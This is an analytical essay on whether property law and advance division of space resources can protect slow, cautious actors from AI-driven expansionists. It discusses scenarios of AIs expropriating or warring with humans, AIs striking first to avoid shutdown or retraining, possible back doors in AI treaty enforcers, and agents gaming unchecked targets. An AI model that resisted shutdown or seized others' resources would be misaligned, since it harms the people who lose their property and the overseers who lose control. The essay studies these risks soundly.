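# Can property rights and law protect patient actors from faster-growing rivals?

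## How patient actors could be displaced, and what property rights would have to protect

People, firms and states differ in how much authority they are willing to give to artificial intelligence (AI). Expansionist actors put growth first, so they will let AI systems invest money, sign contracts and run factories, and will expand as fast as those systems allow. Patient actors do not race, some because they are unwilling to delegate that broadly and others because they want years to think about what future they want before committing resources to it.

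The common worry about this difference is that patient actors could be displaced. They might lose what they own, or they might keep it but end up with such a small share of the total that others decide what the long-term future looks like. One answer is that property rights exist to protect owners like these. Rich countries have many slow, cautious and unproductive owners, and most of them do not lose their houses to more energetic neighbours. If law could protect patient actors in the same way in an economy full of AI, they would have much less reason to race.

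### Why broad delegation may bring faster growth

Suppose two firms have identical AI systems. One lets the systems choose suppliers, set prices and commit capital, and reviews the results at the end of the quarter. The other has its staff approve each decision. The second firm can use only as much of the systems' work as its staff can review, so once they reach that limit, extra computing power doesn't help.

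*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model around this limit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) In the model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result does not keep pace, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long it takes to learn whether a decision was good. So the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check widens.

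The gap hardly mattered for the first popular AI products, because a person can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. Longer and more consequential tasks are harder to check. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone", and they argue that competition makes it in each firm's own interest to deploy AI there anyway. A patient actor, more or less by definition, stays out of that zone. Its position may also worsen over time, because people learn to check expert work by first doing routine work, and fewer people become experts once AI does the routine work.

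The same model gives a reason to discount the expansionist's lead. Unchecked agents can meet their targets without doing what anyone wanted, so some of the measured growth would be counterfeit, with costs that come due later. If the firm that skipped the checks bore all of those costs, caution might well win in the long run. But Catalini and colleagues expect such firms to keep the gains and leave much of the risk to everyone else.

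Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by considering business competition. They expect AI systems to make faster and better decisions about investment and supply chains. Owners can also copy a trained system for little more than the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that insist on strict oversight would fall behind, possibly until they could not compete at all, and investors would have a strong incentive to put their money elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to governments. A state that pulled AI out of its armed forces would endanger its own security, so switching off becomes riskier as dependence grows. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* also gives competitive advantage, economic or political, as the main reason to expect anyone to build broadly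 autonomous AI. These arguments from incentives are more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size.

Keeping close control of an AI might, however, put its owner at little disadvantage. In an earlier essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two kinds of AI assistant. An ambitious one learns what its owner wants over the very long run, and could go on pursuing it after the owner's death. A narrow one learns the smaller goals the owner is working on now, such as arranging a Tuesday appointment or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. Christiano argued that a narrow assistant could also learn the goals "acquire resources" and "keep me in effective control of my AI", so its owner need not be at a serious disadvantage. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) generalized the idea to say that a group of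 humans could follow a strategy analogous to any that a similarly sized AI with hostile or alien goals could use, and gain about as much influence over the long-run future.

In the comments on that post, Wei Dai objected that an AI which defers to its user's short-term wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes. People cannot copy a strategy that is too complex for them to understand. Christiano replied that he meant a wish more like "make me money, and keep me in control of the company" than "start a car company". This helps actors who are willing to give such a broad order, but it does much less for the many patient actors who want to read and approve the plan first.

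Thinking also takes time, whatever the AI is allowed to do. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggested that less reflective or less cautious agents may have a competitive edge even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on the talk gave the example of a race to launch space probes, which would disadvantage people who want to reflect before they launch.

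### Why resources matter for the long-term future

Slow growth matters even if a patient actor is comfortable, because resources at least partly determine whose wishes the future reflects. Carlsmith assumes that a good long-term future requires people or other agents with good values to hold a decent amount of power, though he grants that this is not obvious. Those agents need not do the work themselves. When a parent hires a security guard for the children, the guard does the work, but the parent's values guide it. AI could similarly do nearly all the work, guided by human values.

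But someone has to pay for protection. Carlsmith also says that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money and resources behind them. If actors who never stopped to reflect own most resources, most of what gets built will be what they happened to want.

### The answer from property

Growing faster helps an actor only if it lets the actor take something, or keep something it would otherwise lose. A faster-growing neighbour cannot take an owner's land, machines or savings if ownership is secure. If courts enforce contracts, a patient owner can lease out what it is not using, lend money and pay for protection, and can count on the other parties to meet their obligations years later.

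That leaves the frontier: valuable resources that nobody yet owns or uses, such as most of the solar system. Here the proposal is an advance division, an agreement on who will own which part before anybody arrives. Suppose two actors own 50 units each and the frontier contains another 9,900. If ownership goes to whoever arrives first, the faster actor may take nearly all of it. If the two have already agreed on halves, the slower one owns 4,950 units of frontier whether it sends its first ship next year or after three centuries of thought. It gains nothing by hurrying. (Christiano has a related idea, separating deliberation from competition, so that the rivalry does not shape what people conclude.)

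*The case for AI property rights* (2026) argues that humans could keep their property even if AIs did all the work, human labour became worthless, and humans lived entirely off what they owned. On this view, every other owner would have reason to fear the precedent if these humans lost their property.

### Comfort, holdings and shares

Protecting a patient actor can mean protecting its survival and comfort, so that it keeps enough to live well whatever happens to the rest of its property. It can also mean protecting its holding, which is the total amount it owns, or its share, which is that holding as a fraction of everything owned by anyone. As a small calculation shows, an actor can live comfortably and own a great deal while its share falls to almost nothing.

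Let two actors start with 50 units each. The patient one grows at 2% a year and the expansionist one at 5%.

| Years | Patient actor's holding | Expansionist actor's holding | Patient actor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 25 | 82 | 169 | 33% |
| 50 | 135 | 573 | 19% |
| 100 | 362 | 6,575 | 5% |
| 200 | 2,624 | 864,629 | 0.3% |

After a century the patient actor has about 362 units, seven times what it started with. But its share has fallen from half to about a twentieth, without anyone stealing from it, breaking a contract or changing a law.

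The two actors start with equal holdings, so the patient actor's share after *t* years is 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.02)^*t*). Since 1.05/1.02 is about 1.03, the ratio of the expansionist's holdings to the patient actor's doubles roughly every 24 years. Only the gap between the growth rates matters, so growing at 4% instead of 2% would leave the patient actor with 28% after a century rather than 5%, but its share would still fall toward zero.

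A temporary gap in growth rates does less damage. Suppose the patient actor grows at 2% for ten years while it deliberates, then matches its rival's 5% permanently. Its share falls from 50% to about 43% and stays there, a loss many people would think acceptable. The greater danger is a gap that never closes, or growth that accelerates, since the same ten-year delay would then lose the patient actor a larger share.

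Kulveit and colleagues make much the same distinction, though they write about humanity as a whole losing ground to AI systems, not slow humans losing ground to fast ones. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may even get richer, but their influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. The table shows a case of relative disempowerment.

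How bad that is depends on what the patient actor wants. A community that wants to live in its own way on its own land has lost little, and has seven times as much to do it with. But an actor that cares how all of space gets used, or whether anyone anywhere creates suffering on a vast scale, has lost most of its influence.

Ordinary property law protects an actor's holdings but doesn't guarantee it a constant share of total wealth. A legal system that did would have to hold fast growers back or tax them for the benefit of slow ones. Dividing the frontier in advance goes further because it fixes each actor's share of those resources, but owners can still use them more or less productively. If the expansionist makes its half far more productive, the patient actor's share of total wealth still falls. The argument from property is therefore strongest for an actor that wants to keep what it has,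 while one that wants to keep its share would need protection beyond property rights.

### Title and secure property

Title is a legally recognised claim to own something. Secure property is title that other people actually respect, whether because someone enforces it, because respecting it suits them, or because social norms forbid taking what others own. If an army drives a family off its farm, the family may still hold title through a valid deed, but its property is not secure.

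Besley and Ghatak (2010) note in *Property Rights and Economic Development* that the central results of economics about competitive markets assume well-defined property rights that cost nothing to enforce. They drop this assumption and give each owner some probability of expropriation, which means losing property without consent or fair payment. In their simplest model, a farmer decides how hard to work, knowing that someone may take the harvest. Expected output is proportional to the square root of effort, and each unit of effort takes one unit of leisure. The farmer's best choice of effort is then proportional to the square of the probability of keeping the crop.

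In Besley and Ghatak's model, a farmer with an even chance of losing the crop works a quarter as much as one who is certain to keep it, and grows half as much. Because the insecure farmer keeps that smaller crop only half the time, expected takings are a quarter of what they would be with full security. This can happen even if both farmers hold identical deeds. Besley and Ghatak do not distinguish at this stage between theft and taxation, which suits this problem because a patient actor can lose its property to a hostile legislature as well as to a hostile army.

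Owners can also spend effort guarding what they have, which the same authors call guard labour. In one version of the model, where farmers are not short of labour, guarding rises with the danger up to a point and may then fall, because a farmer who expects to lose the crop grows less and has less worth guarding. Insecurity can therefore harm patient actors before anyone takes anything. An owner who expects expropriation invests less and may spend more on defence, so weak protection could be one reason a patient actor grows at 2% and not 5%.

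Patient actors can do without speed only if their property is secure, which takes more than title, even when others may be vastly richer and stronger. This requires four conditions. Stronger parties must respect the title of weaker ones, even when they could take the property and get away with it. Someone must allocate frontiers fairly, so that ownership does not simply go to whoever arrives first. Owners must contain their side effects, because heat, shade and debris can ruin a neighbour's property without anyone trespassing on it. Enforcement must last for as long as the patient actor means to wait and reach all of its property, however distant.

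## The case for law: why stronger actors might respect weaker owners

Strong owners might leave weaker ones alone because they rely on property law in their dealings with one another, and may not be able to violate weaker owners' rights without undermining the law that protects their own. Most people who make this argument are thinking of AI systems as the strong party and humans as the weak one. It also applies to a patient community living beside a firm or state run largely by AI, because it depends on what the strong owners stand to lose, not on what kind of entity they are.

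### Choosing neighbours by their law

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his undergraduates what sort of future robots they would like. Most wanted feeble robots that were short, stupid, easy to kill and without values of their own. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts were more willing to accept impressive robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. In "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared the question to choosing a new country.

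People who had to emigrate would want a country that paid well for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence down. Few would look for one whose people were sickly and unintelligent, or choose by reading surveys of national values. Retired people would care less about wages but just as much about prices and safety. Hanson expected humans to be like working migrants until robots became vastly more capable than people, and like retirees afterwards. By then humans would have little to sell, so they would mostly need the robots to respect their property.

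He attached the condition that robots should keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. If humans and robots had separate land registries, the robots could destroy the human one and their own deeds would still be valid. Wiping out the human deeds would be harder if all deeds sat in one registry and the same courts heard every dispute. The robots could still strike out the human entries one by one, so a shared law protects its weaker users only if the stronger ones have some further reason to leave them in.

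Hanson argued that humans' "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable place in the robots' world, though not a central one. He was perhaps also offering secure holdings, but not a lasting share. He allowed that the robots' values would matter a little, since robots with votes might overturn the law and unhappy ones might revolt. One commenter added that any such law would need effective ways to stop anyone from centralising power.

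### Why taking from one owner might frighten the rest

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, treats property as a focal point in a coordination game. In a coordination game, each person does best by matching what the others do, and a focal point is the choice that everyone expects everyone else to make. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock because each thinks the other will. Similarly, people can leave their houses unguarded if everyone treats whoever holds the deed as the owner, and everyone has a reason to do so because they want the same treatment.

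If a group of powerful owners takes everything from a weaker group, the remaining owners learn that a deed no longer protects everybody, and each has to wonder who will be next. They may then guard more and invest less, like the insecure farmers in Besley and Ghatak's model. Even owners who are never robbed will suffer, because other people work less and there is less to buy. If the powerful foresee this, they have a reason to hold back. Assadi stresses that the argument doesn't require the strong to like the weak, share their values, fear them or even trade with them.

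Assadi's example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Divided among some 340 million people, that wealth would come to about $3,000 each. Assadi thinks affection for Alaskans is part of the reason nobody does this, but the main reason is the damage it would do to everyone's trust in property. It is hard to tell from the example which motive matters more. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview, Filan objected that Alaskans would put up some fight and that other Americans are in much the same position as an Alaskan. An AI that does all the useful work is not in the same position as an idle human.

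Assadi uses Soviet Russia to show the damage done by destroying trust in property. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to eliminate private trade. By the figures he gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy was not the only cause of these declines. Because the Bolsheviks targeted nearly every owner in the country, their failure is good evidence that a complex economy needs property, but weaker evidence about what happens when the strong rob one small group.

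Assadi argues that AIs might respect property even if they have no instinct to do so, because people probably have no such instinct either. Hunter-gatherer bands commonly make skilled hunters share their kills, and they punish refusal with ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. If secure property arose because large societies need it, a large society of AIs may need it too. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. Assadi would therefore give property rights to AIs with stable long-term goals, so that they have savings they could lose if the system collapses. Humans could still own land, companies and computers, but not the AIs themselves.

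### How much fear is enough

Suppose the weak own 10% of everything and the strong own the other 90%. If the strong seize the 10% and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each one's holdings rise by 10/90, or about 11%. The strong benefit overall only if the seizure adds less than that to their own expected losses from later expropriation and a poorer economy. If the weak own only 0.1%, the gain is about 0.1%, so a much smaller expected loss would deter the strong.

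These figures are easier to judge as yearly risks. Suppose the strong discount future income at 5% a year, and a seizure adds a yearly risk that each of them will lose everything. If the victims' share is *s*, the others gain *s*/(1 − *s*) of what they already had, and an added yearly risk of 0.05 × *s*/(1 − *s*) cancels that gain.

| Share the weak own | Gain to the others from seizing it | Added yearly risk that cancels the gain |
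|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 0.56%, or 1 in 180 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

So owning a small share offers some protection. In the earlier example of two actors growing at different rates, the temptation to rob the patient one would have fallen along with its share. But with no other owners to alarm, the expansionist could take everything without setting a precedent. Assadi's argument therefore applies only when there are several strong owners who can't be sure of one another.

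Robbing a small owner may also set a weaker precedent. If robbing someone with 0.1% alarms other owners only a hundredth as much as robbing someone with 10%, the smaller owner is no safer than the larger one. If the strong can separate the victim from other owners as a special case, the robbery might hardly alarm those owners.

Filan proposed that owners who do nothing useful form such a class. AIs that still do useful work could agree to rob idle humans without fearing for their own property. Assadi answered that those AIs won't be useful forever. He imagined three grades of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest. Grade A does useful work now but will one day be obsolete and live off its savings, as the humans do. Grade A would therefore be foolish to accept a rule that allows anyone useless to be robbed. The best AIs may never fear obsolescence, but they would still employ weaker ones, and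 Assadi thinks that robbing humans could provoke those workers into something like a general strike, or at least demands for higher pay.

Filan then supposed that the best AIs did 60% of the work and lesser ones did 40%. He argued that the best could destroy the rest and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror has been able to do. Assadi suggested that the threatened AIs might wreck the computers first, and that small models may always suit simple, repetitive jobs better. He agreed that the future security of computers is an open question. Assadi's point about obsolescence is more convincing, but it holds only if AI progress continues long after humans have stopped working. Once some AIs know that nothing better will ever replace them, their only reason to spare idle owners is that they depend on weaker AIs.

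### Other rules the strong could settle on

Owners who can settle on one property rule could later replace it with another. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi considers three replacements that would leave humans with nothing: property rights only for a single dominant AI, only for AIs with superhuman powers of coordination, or for all AIs but no humans.

A dominant AI that could do everything for itself would not need anyone's trust. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if such an AI appears, but he thinks this is unlikely. The usual way it is expected to happen is through a software explosion, in which AI improves its own software and the better software then makes further improvements even faster. Whether that happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows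 down if it is below. Assadi gives about even odds that *r* has been above 1 in recent years. But in those years researchers also had more and more chips and data, whereas in a software explosion the stock of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to generate all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10%.

He instead expects AIs to join the human economy gradually, because they are brilliant at some tasks but poor at others and will need human partners for a while. His examples from around the start of 2026 include trouble booking flights. Gaps like that can close quickly, so his argument holds only if other weaknesses last long enough for AIs to build up property within the human system.

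AIs with exceptional powers of coordination could combine against humans without needing property law to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that coordination would ever become that easy. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal because each hides what it knows, or because neither can bind its future self. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are very hard to interpret, and a treaty-enforcing AI that two rivals build together might contain a hidden back door. Nor does a big gap in organising skill have to end in theft. Amazon runs on contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, and it leaves his stall alone. (He also has the protection of a state stronger than Amazon, which humans might not have against AIs.)

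Filan thought the gap might turn out more like the one between people and animals. People don't trade with ants, and they kill pigs even though pigs would rather live. Assadi cited the researcher Katja Grace, who argues that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. If we could, we might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans, unlike ants, can understand an offer and keep their side of it. On pigs, Assadi said that animals don't respect anyone else's life in return. That distinction is fair, but pigs are still a problem for his argument, because most people who eat pork don't worry that some stronger being will copy their example. Assadi thinks AIs would worry, because they would know that better AIs were coming.

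A rule that only AIs may own things would be simple to state, which is useful in a focal point. Assadi replies that most natural dividing lines between groups never lead to war, let alone extermination, and he sees no reason why coalitions would not mix humans and AIs. But he thinks denying AIs any rights would make the line between humans and AIs more prominent, since slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people.

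The more AIs there are, however, the more likely it is that one of them breaks the rule. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying some expropriation, and that one breach would leave the others less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI tries it is about 10% with 20 AIs and 39% with 100. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that other AIs would police the offender. Having more strong owners can therefore help or harm weak ones, because each strong owner has more others to fear if property becomes insecure, but there are also more who might violate property rights.

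Assadi puts the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. A patient owner could still lose a lot in the futures Assadi counts as safe. He expects AIs to own most property eventually, and some wars and expropriations to continue. He concludes from conquests such as those of Tasmania, the Cherokee and the Indian princes that the strong rarely profit by taking everything, but he accepts that taking some of it can be profitable.

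### How repeated trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for AI property rights on different grounds. They consider AIs with roughly human-level abilities and goals that differ somewhat from ours. Under present law, the company that owns such an AI would want to shut it down or retrain it, and governments would take the company's side. The AI would want to prevent this. Each party then has a reason to strike first, and hard enough that the other can't recover. The payoffs below list the AIs' result first and the humans' second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, since the exact figures are arbitrary.

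| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side attacks, attacking back gives 1,000 and ignoring it gives nothing. If the other side does not attack, attacking gives 5,000 and ignoring it gives 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

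Humans and AIs can't escape the prisoner's dilemma by signing a contract not to attack, because if either broke it there might be no courts left, or nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that promising AIs better treatment, such as a right not to be switched off, would be enough. AIs would submit to human demands only if that gave them more than the 1,000 they get from war, and humans would keep making demands as long as this gave them more than the 3,000 they get from leaving AIs alone. With 5,000 to divide, a split of 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for AIs satisfies both. If the prize were 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no split would give both sides enough. AIs would also expect humans to break the promise, because keeping it would be a continuing burden on them. A patient owner would have the same reason to doubt a stronger neighbour's bare promise to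 leave it alone.

Trade is more promising because both parties gain from it. But in a sale, the buyer might not pay and the seller might not deliver.

| | Both perform | One cheats | Neither performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No enforceable contract** | 3 each | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the victim | 1 each |
| **Enforceable contract** | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each |

Without a contract, this is a small prisoner's dilemma, so neither party trades. Once a cheated party can sue, cheating earns only 2 while performing earns 3, so both perform. A successful attack would earn 5,000, but it ends the game, while the parties can keep trading. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each has earned 5,001.

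Peace still isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking too. The parties are now in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but safe only if the others cooperate. Legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries could help by making the trades possible, and granting these rights early would be a costly signal that humans mean to trade.

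In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier interview, Filan asked whether reputation could do the same job as law, since few people go to court over a bad purchase. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot. But it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and large deals between strangers usually need the backing of courts. Reputation also does little to protect an AI whose owner may lawfully empty its bank account.

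Much of the value of trade in this model comes from the long run. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting because, they argue, it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. But that holds only if the discount rate is low enough. If each round of trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, then trading forever is worth 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. That limit works out to a discount rate of about 20% a year for parties who trade every day, but only about 3% for those who trade every week. Any chance that one side will soon have nothing worth buying lowers the value of future trade in the same way.

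They also give an attacker the same total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as though it forfeited everything it had already earned. A real attacker would keep its earnings and could also take its weaker partner's, so the prize would grow as the partner got richer.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that finds less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each side still had things to sell, so the findings may not apply when one side has run out.

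### When the weak have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. They hope human work will stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays an accountant $300 instead, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI could hire humans for the same reason. If its scarcest resource were computer chips, it might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for work it valued more.

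This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI short of energy would rather take the power people were using and do the work itself, more efficiently.

Patient owners may have land, minerals or capital even when nobody wants their labour. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs could buy such resources peacefully, but that this trade would end once the resources had changed hands. An owner who leases them out instead has something to offer every year. Yet repeated trade protects people who lease out what they own less than it protects workers. A strong party that kills its workers loses their work, but one that dispossesses its landlord keeps the land and stops paying rent. Many patient actors could end up living off what they own, and would then have the weaker protection.

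Assadi's argument is meant for this case, because it relies on other owners' fears to protect humans, not on anything humans sell. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, it requires many separate owners who believe that what happens to idle humans is a sign of what could happen to them.

The losses from fighting give weak owners some protection under either argument. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. The same calculation works for very unequal opponents. If the strong side owns 90% and is 99% sure to win, a war that destroys 20% of everything leaves it with 79% on average, which is less than it already has. But if the war destroyed only 5%, the strong side would expect 94% and would gain by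 fighting. Salib and Goldstein conclude that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore such losses, because it would need to win quickly and with little damage, before humans could wreck what it wanted. They agree that neither the losses from war nor the gains from trade would restrain an AI that powerful.

### AIs as taxpayers

Technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AIs to working taxpayers and humans to pensioners in "Give AIs a stake in the future". An American with a six-figure income gives up roughly a fifth of it to support old people. Very few such earners would give a stranger that much out of kindness, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or moving abroad. They might well leave if the tax were 99%, or if the law barred them from working. Patel concludes that humans should let AIs prosper within the law and tax them at a rate they would accept.

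He thinks AIs would stay because humans start out owning the computing power, the capital and the factories. AI-run companies could try to build their own civilisation in the desert, but rivals that leased car factories and bought electricity from humans would grow faster.

The example of pensioners is reassuring partly because workers expect to grow old, much as Assadi's grade A AIs expect to become obsolete. But pensioners also vote, and many have working children who love them. Assadi was reluctant to rely on the example because people have special norms about the old that AIs might not share.

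Patel's tax would keep a patient actor's share from shrinking toward zero, which property rights alone can't do. In the earlier example, the two actors grow at 2% and 5% a year. If the expansionist hands over a fifth of its growth every year, it grows at 4%, and the patient actor adds the payments to its own 2%. The patient actor's share then falls from a half to about a third and stays there. But the payment grows as the expansionist gets richer, so the expansionist would save more each year by leaving. Leaving would also become easier as AIs came to own their own factories and power plants.

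## The case for dividing resources before expansion begins

An expansionist would have to pay Patel's tax every year, and would have more reason each year to leave instead. If resources are divided in advance, the expansionist makes its main concession once, before anyone has reached the frontier and perhaps before anyone knows who will get there first. Such an agreement can protect a patient actor's share of the frontier as well as what it already holds, however long it takes to think.

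### Letting AI compete while people think

Christiano's essay on decoupling deliberation from competition is about people who want time to deliberate, by which he means working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, building infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that it pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to trust whichever AI is available first, leaving them with values they would never have chosen.

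To pause their competition while they think, two people, Alice and Bob, would have to stop fighting and stop any economic development that might put one of them ahead. Christiano calls this a tall order and suggests separating the competition from the thinking instead. Alice and Bob each have an AI that makes money, keeps its owner safe and fights wars if necessary, while the two of them go on talking at a human pace. Once they know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained.

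This is of little use to a patient actor who refuses to delegate broadly, as are Christiano's broad orders to an AI. Dividing the frontier could help even that actor, since it would not need an agent to win resources it already owned.

Christiano doesn't expect the separation to be complete. Alice and Bob need to talk in order to think well, but either could use the conversation to manipulate the other, and fear of this gives both a reason to become smarter quickly. Bargaining is also difficult because their AIs compete at full speed while they talk slowly, and it may become obvious that Alice or Bob has far more power before they have agreed on anything. Both would have promised to treat each other with respect while they didn't know who would come out ahead, but the winner has much less reason to do so afterwards. Christiano suggests, without much confidence, that they could quickly sign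 a minimal agreement to divide resources later, according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never seen the result.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Decoupling depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, that people can match the influence of a similarly sized rival. The name comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too.

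Christiano applies the idea more loosely. Suppose hostile AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AIs and equally good at acquiring influence. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much as the AIs, so humans would keep 99%. Similarly, a patient actor with half of all resources could have its AI make the same investments as its rival's AI, collect the profits for itself, and expect to keep half.

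He presents this as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not be able to build AIs that do what they want. Even if they can, other problems remain. Humans need food and clean air, so an AI that needs neither can threaten them with a plague, and they can't make the same threat back. A small group also can't copy a large group's strategies when those depend on finding allies with the same values. The list persuaded at least one commenter that the assumption is mostly false.

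Wei Dai built a small game to show the problem that threats of mutual loss create. At most one of its two players, A and B, can win, and both can lose.

| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to A** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Value to B** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A is the more altruistic player, who would like to win but is fairly content with a future that B controls. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. Pressing it gives A a 60% chance of winning; otherwise both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

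On B's turn, pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, and surrendering guarantees 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins everything without pressing the button.

A is at a disadvantage because only B can use the button as a threat. Both players have the same button, but A would rather surrender than press it. Moving second wouldn't help A, because B would press at once and A's expected payoff would be 1.2. Christiano's list includes a similar case, in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% can't credibly make the same threat.

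Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people who care about the distant future mostly care about long-run resources, and that the total of these is close to fixed, so one side's gain is nearly always the other's loss. He also expected the parties to avoid most waste by negotiating. Wei Dai answered that negotiation was easy in his game too, and that the cautious player still lost even though nobody pressed the button and nothing was wasted. If resources are divided in advance, a patient actor that cares about everybody's survival could likewise end up with a poor share unless both sides have already given up threats like pressing the button.

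### What racing costs, and what waiting costs

Another of Wei Dai's models shows how much two sides could save by agreeing. Each owns half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second galaxy by using up part of what they own. Each side's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total resources used. When both have used an amount *c*, using slightly more gains 1/(4*c*) per unit, so they stop at *c* = 0.25, where the extra gain only equals the extra resources used. Each has then used up half of its original property and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy equally, each would have finished with the equivalent of a whole one. A side that used nothing while its rival used any amount would get none of the second galaxy.

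Greenblatt doubted that a race would be so wasteful. As he understood it, a tiny fraction of an actor's resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum possible speed, so using more would gain little. Wei Dai thought actors could still put additional resources into more ships and escorts. Neither had worked out the physics. But even if the race wasted little, a patient actor would still arrive after others had claimed the territory.

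The researcher Lukas Finnveden raised the same worry with Christiano in the comments on the decoupling essay. He wrote that competition would probably lead to colonisation as fast as possible, and that some ships would travel so far that their passengers could never again take part in a common discussion. If attack were easier than defence in space, wars might also destroy much of what everyone was competing for. Christiano agreed that this was perhaps the most likely single reason to settle matters in advance. One way would be through "secure space rights", which are binding commitments to respect property, never fight wars and divide the cosmos in a way everyone could accept.

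Christiano was otherwise not very worried about delay. He estimated that each year of delay would lose everyone together roughly a billionth of total value, because astronomical changes take billions of years. Waiting a century would then lose one part in ten million, and waiting ten thousand years would lose one part in 100,000. On this estimate, a century of thought is worthwhile if it improves what people do with the rest by more than 0.00001%.

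Actors lose very little by waiting if everyone waits, but one that waits alone under a first-come, first-served rule could lose nearly everything. Dividing resources in advance would bring that actor's loss down towards the tiny loss everyone shares. The estimate of this shared loss also assumes that a star is worth as much in a thousand years as it is today. For someone who discounts the future at 2% a year, a century's delay would remove 86% of the frontier's value, and many expansionists may discount the future in this way.

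Finnveden pointed out that discussion among biological humans is slow, so fast ships could leave before it finished. Christiano accepted this. He had imagined ten years or more for deliberation, maybe a generation, and said even that might be unrealistic. His best single guess was that some people, perhaps many, would take years or decades to decide what to do with their resources, and that others would already have reached quick agreements that spared them a huge loss for being slow. He did not think this guess was especially likely to be right.

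He also doubted that anyone could understand the situation well enough to set a fair division directly. It would be easier to agree on a process for deciding that is flexible enough to handle surprises. But a process protects a patient actor less than a fixed share, such as 40% guaranteed by treaty, because an actor with only a right to take part in later talks has to trust whoever runs them.

### Why a leader might accept 60%

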